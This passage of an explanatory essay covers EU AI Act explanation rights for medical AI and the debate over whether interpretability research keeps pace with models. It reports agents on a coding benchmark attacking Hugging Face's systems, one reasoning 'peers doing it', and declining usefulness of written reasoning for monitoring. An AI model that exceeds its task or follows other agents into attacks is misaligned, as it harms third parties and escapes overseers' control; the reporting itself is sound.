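- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where it will limit the duties, including those in Article 13, because device law already gives equal or better protection.
- Systems already on the market before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Manufacturers can keep selling new copies of an exempt system.
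- Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

The duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving device law to a different part of the Act, which would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center explains. The Commission could still add specific requirements later. The July regulation moved machinery law in this way, but not medical device law. The Parliament aims to vote on its position on the December proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

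The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it is much narrower than the general right for patients that Frasson and colleagues imply. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices qualify as high-risk through Annex I, so a patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of an ordinary MRI diagnosis. There may be exceptions, because Annex III includes systems that decide which emergency patients need care first. Where the right applies, the person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, but this does not explain how the model calculated its result.

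Data protection law gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions, and the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where that right doesn't apply. But that right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone, so it usually won't help a patient whose doctor made the diagnosis after considering a model's output.

### Which kind of understanding is needed?

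People who ask for an explanation of medical AI want it for different purposes, and few of those require knowing what the model computes:

| Purpose | What a person needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a model for a hospital | How accurate it is on similar patients and scanners |
| Diagnosing one patient | Where the finding is, how uncertain it is and whether other evidence agrees |
| Looking for shortcuts | Which changes to a scan change the output |
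| Investigating a mistake | What data and software produced that output |
| Agreeing to treatment | The diagnosis, the alternatives, the AI's role and the goal engineers gave it |
| Predicting what the model will do in untested situations | What steps it computes |
| Learning something new about a disease | Why its answers are correct |

Whether a doctor with one patient needs an explanation depends a lot on whether the doctor can check the model's answer. If a model reports a small bleed and marks the place, a radiologist can look there and check. The mark is useful even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its answer, because the radiologist is judging the scan, not the model. This works less well when the model misses something, because there is no mark to check.

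If a model predicts a patient's ten-year risk of dementia, the radiologist can't check the prediction by looking at the scan. A plausible heatmap is most dangerous in this situation, because it can make the prediction seem more certain without giving the doctor a way to check it. The doctor has to rely on how often such predictions came true for similar patients, and a hospital that doesn't have those results shouldn't accept a heatmap in their place.

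## Will human understanding fall further behind?

A hospital that chooses a model by its test results depends on people who can design good tests and make sense of the failures. In *Science* in June 2026, Horvitz and West warned that three trends could cause human understanding to fall behind AI: AI increasingly trains and evaluates other AI, AI agents interact in societies of their own, and AI may come to model people better than people understand AI.

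### How much of the warning is measured?

AI is already commonly used to judge AI, even in research meant to explain it. In Wesp and colleagues' study, for example, MedGemma both named the features and took the test of whether the names were right. Investigators also depend on AI when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that the agents left so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

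The same incident shows agents influencing each other. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but added "peers doing it. We should continue." Even someone who understood that agent's weights perfectly would need to know what the other agents were doing to explain its decision. Groups also become complicated quickly as they grow, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. But a single incident can't show whether people understand such groups less well than they used to.

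The idea that AI will model people better than people understand AI is mostly a forecast. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but that doesn't show that they can predict what the person will do. To measure the trend, researchers could compare how well a model predicts people's choices with how well people predict the model's choices, and repeat the test every year.

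There is better evidence about the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, which seems to be getting less informative. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning was never a complete explanation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. Still, written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read.

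Two leading research teams have also become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His main reason is that AI systems are already misbehaving and someone urgently has to find out why. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The change may slow progress towards a full explanation, but it is weak evidence that one is impossible.

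### Is it too hard to find the parts that matter?

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical limit. To explain one behaviour of a model, researchers often look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. Smaller circuits are easier to understand.

Suppose a small network labels a scan "abnormal" if at least one of its three units is active, and it gives that label to all six scans in a test:

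- Unit A is active for scans 1, 2 and 3.
- Unit B is active for scans 4, 5 and 6.
- Unit C is active for scans 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The smallest circuit that labels all six scans correctly consists of units A and B. A person can try all eight combinations of three units, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists call this puzzle set cover. No known method always finds the smallest answer in a reasonable time, and most experts think none exists. Finding a network's smallest circuit is at least as hard, because a network can contain any set-cover puzzle. It can be even harder if the circuit has to work for every possible input instead of just six, because checking a proposed circuit may take an enormous number of runs.

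In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many searches of this kind in multilayer perceptrons, basic networks with several layers of simple units. They proved that many of the searches are intractable in the worst case, meaning that the computation required can grow too fast to be practical as the network gets bigger. Some are intractable even if an approximate answer would do. Other, more modest searches are tractable.

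These results rule out a fast method that works on every network, but not one that works on most of the networks engineers train. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route through many addresses is intractable in the worst case, but delivery companies routinely use software that finds good routes.

Approximate answers can also be good enough for some searches. One quick method is to repeatedly pick the unit that is active for the most unexplained scans. In the example, this method picks C first and then needs both A and B, so it ends up with three units instead of two. A person who could understand the two-unit circuit could probably also understand the three-unit one. Mathematicians have proved that with 1,000 scans, this method never uses more than about 7.5 times the smallest possible number of units.

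Researchers do find circuits in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to trace circuits of individual units in language models, and these circuits affected what the models did. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The complexity results apply equally to human researchers and to AIs doing the same research, since a search that is intractable for every computer is intractable for a computer running an AI. They therefore give reason to doubt that anyone will find the smallest circuits in all large models, but not to think that humans in particular will fall behind.

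### Do most neurons have one job?

A circuit is only useful as an explanation if people can tell what its units do. In language models, researchers often study units called neurons. A neuron calculates a single number, its activation, and then adds

activation × w

to the model's activity, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. The activation can be positive or negative, and researchers call these the neuron's two poles.

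Because of superposition, many researchers stopped trying to read neurons one at a time and turned to sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the view that neurons are tangled, now rejects it. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures come from preliminary audits by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

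The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if we count only strong responses and several related jobs if we also count weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things have a sensible history. During training, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think these responses were unrelated.

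Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs, with newer design improvements but the same size and training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but after the retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn, not to make them readable. If this result holds up, it is a counterexample to the idea that better AI is always harder to understand.

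Most earlier studies had looked at what makes a neuron respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic also looked at what a neuron contributes to the output. They translated these contributions into words with the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

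One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron responds missed this connection completely.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The lens may also miss contributions that don't correspond to a word. They found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so making it get the fact wrong usually means changing many of them. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

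In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that other training had hidden in a model. People can therefore use what they learn from neurons, though they can sometimes get the same results without reading them.

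Other researchers dispute how much has changed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions to Cammarata's essay:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
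- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting, but not a significant change to the overall picture.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still unclear.

None of this work examined a model that reads MRI scans. Neuro-VL writes its answers with Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Cammarata audited, so the neurons in that part may be similarly readable. This inference doesn't extend to the network that first turns the scan into numbers, where any response to a lesion has to begin.

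### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because a neuron can have a correct label while nobody knows how the model uses it. Suppose that whether a model calls a scan urgent depends on 20 neurons, each either active or inactive. Even if someone has labelled all 20 correctly, the labels don't show which of the more than a million combinations of active and inactive neurons lead to "urgent".

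A model would be easier to understand if it used only a few neurons at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a test of this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. Within those groups, the researchers kept the 320 most active neurons out of every 4,096 and switched off the rest. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

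However, this was a single model. The pseudonymous critics inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They worked out how many neurons each model had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. For the four families of models that don't use experts, they found:

| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
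| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed went up, because larger models have many more neurons. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need about six weeks of full-time work for a single token in the smallest Gemma model, and more than two years in the largest.

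This is the clearest measurement showing that larger models are harder to follow. The difficulty grows more slowly than size, though, since the largest Gemma model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest but needs only about 20 times as many neurons. Even the smallest model is too big to read neuron by neuron, so people already need some kind of summary.

Explaining one particular behaviour may require less reading than the numbers suggest. Keeping the loss low means preserving everything the model does with a token, including grammar and punctuation. Someone who wants to know only why the model wrote "John" can ignore most of that.

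The critics also found that Goodfire's figure of about 8% depends on leaving out the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is always on, which Goodfire had left untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

### Can AI do the explaining?

No team of people could describe millions of neurons by hand, so researchers have AI do most of the work. This is called automated interpretability, and a typical version has four steps:

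1. Software collects passages that make a neuron respond strongly.
2. An AI agent studies them and writes a short description, such as "responds to mentions of Colorado". It may also run experiments.
3. A second AI model receives the description and some new passages, and predicts where the neuron will respond.
4. Software compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model given the description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also report that AI could use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

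In the remaining, more demanding test, the team switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's real activations with ones that an AI had guessed from its description. The guesses repaired 73% as much of the damage as perfect guesses would have, measured by the model's loss. This result applies only to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

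The 95% is weaker evidence than the 73%, even though it is higher. If a neuron responds only to collapsed lungs, the vague description "medical text" would be enough to distinguish the passages that activate it from random ones, most of which have nothing to do with medicine. The same description would do badly if the other passages were about pneumonia. A description has to be more precise to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.

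An obvious objection to automated interpretability is that people who can't understand one AI would have to trust an explanation written by another AI that they also can't understand. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in roughly this position, since they needed help from agents they knew were unreliable.

The usual reply is that people can test an explanation without knowing how the AI came up with it. Suppose an AI says that a neuron in an X-ray model responds to fluid around the lungs. The neuron should then respond to new X-rays that show fluid but not to those that show only a pacemaker, and switching it off should change the diagnosis. A person can choose the X-rays, hide them from the AI and count the correct predictions. The AI can't pass with an explanation that merely sounds convincing, because the score depends on the neuron's actual activations.

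This is a good reply as far as it goes, but a few things limit it.

The tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. The description of the "John" neuron missed what its two uses had in common, and might still have scored well on passages about either one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters recalls that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen before. An explanation could predict a neuron's responses to ordinary text very well and still fail to anticipate such behaviour. Similarly, a description of an MRI model could work for images from every scanner in the test but not for images from a new one.

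High scores can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders got high scores despite being partly random, so researchers need to show that their descriptions do much better than descriptions of something meaningless.

The last limit is that testing an explanation helps people trust it much more than it helps them understand it. If an AI explains a diagnosis with 50,000 accurate descriptions and a correct account of how they combine, tests might convince a doctor that the explanation is right. The doctor still wouldn't understand the diagnosis, just as mathematicians wouldn't learn the idea behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by checking it in Lean. For people to both trust and understand the explanation, the AI would also have to make it short enough to read, and people would have to test whether the short version still predicts what the model does.

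### Three rates that people treat as one

The claim that understanding is falling behind conflates how fast models grow in size, how fast their abilities grow, and how fast researchers learn to explain them.

Size is a poor guide to how hard a model is to explain, though it is the easiest of these to measure. Cammarata's version of InceptionV1 became much more readable without changing size. Networks that go through grokking tend to get simpler as they get better. A larger model can also have a separate neuron for each kind of car where a smaller one has a single neuron for all cars, so it has more neurons to read, but each has a more specific meaning.

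A model's abilities can improve without the model getting larger, for example when engineers use better training data or give it more time to work on a problem. These abilities have improved very quickly. In 2023 no AI could have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2026 Claude proved it with a mathematician's guidance. But not every new ability needs a completely new explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature to add 6 and 9 and to work out a journal's year in a citation, so someone who had explained the addition already knew part of how it handled the citation.

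Growth in explanation is the hardest to measure because researchers have no agreed unit for it. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 2026 figure is more than fifty times as high, but the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much understanding grew.

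Even if people agreed on a unit, they could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the gap was widening. Suppose a model contains 1,000 separate mechanisms, and researchers can explain 10 of them. Two years later the best model has 100,000 mechanisms, and they can explain 5,000. The share they can explain has risen from 1% to 5%, but the number they can't explain has risen from 990 to 95,000. A hospital needs to know whether any of the unexplained mechanisms will misread its patients' scans, and it can't learn that from either figure.

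### What would show the gap widening?

It would be more useful to measure whether researchers can answer particular questions about models, and to repeat the same tests on each new generation. Any of these results would be evidence that the gap is widening:

- Engineers plant shortcuts or hidden behaviours in models, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays. Researchers with the best current tools and a fixed number of hours find a smaller share of them in each generation.
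- AI-written descriptions of neurons predict real activations less accurately in more capable models, although the test stays the same.
- Researchers switch off every part of a model that they can't explain, and the rest can do a smaller share of what the whole model does.
- Someone inserts errors into AI-written explanations, and people working with whatever help they normally use catch fewer of them each year.

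Steady or improving results would be evidence that the gap isn't widening, even if models kept getting larger.

Most of the evidence so far comes from one model or one moment. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra comes closer to showing change over time, because it found that the newer model's reasoning was harder to monitor than the older one's. But it covers only what people can learn from a model's written reasoning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of Anthropic's alignment methods, sees a wider problem. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that checking models for bad behaviour "is starting to get really hard", and that new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, will be needed to keep up.

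inneratom-ai has counted how many neurons matter in models of different sizes, but these counts don't measure how well anyone can explain those neurons. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next. If it used the same labelling test on small and large models, the results would show whether neurons get harder to describe as models grow.
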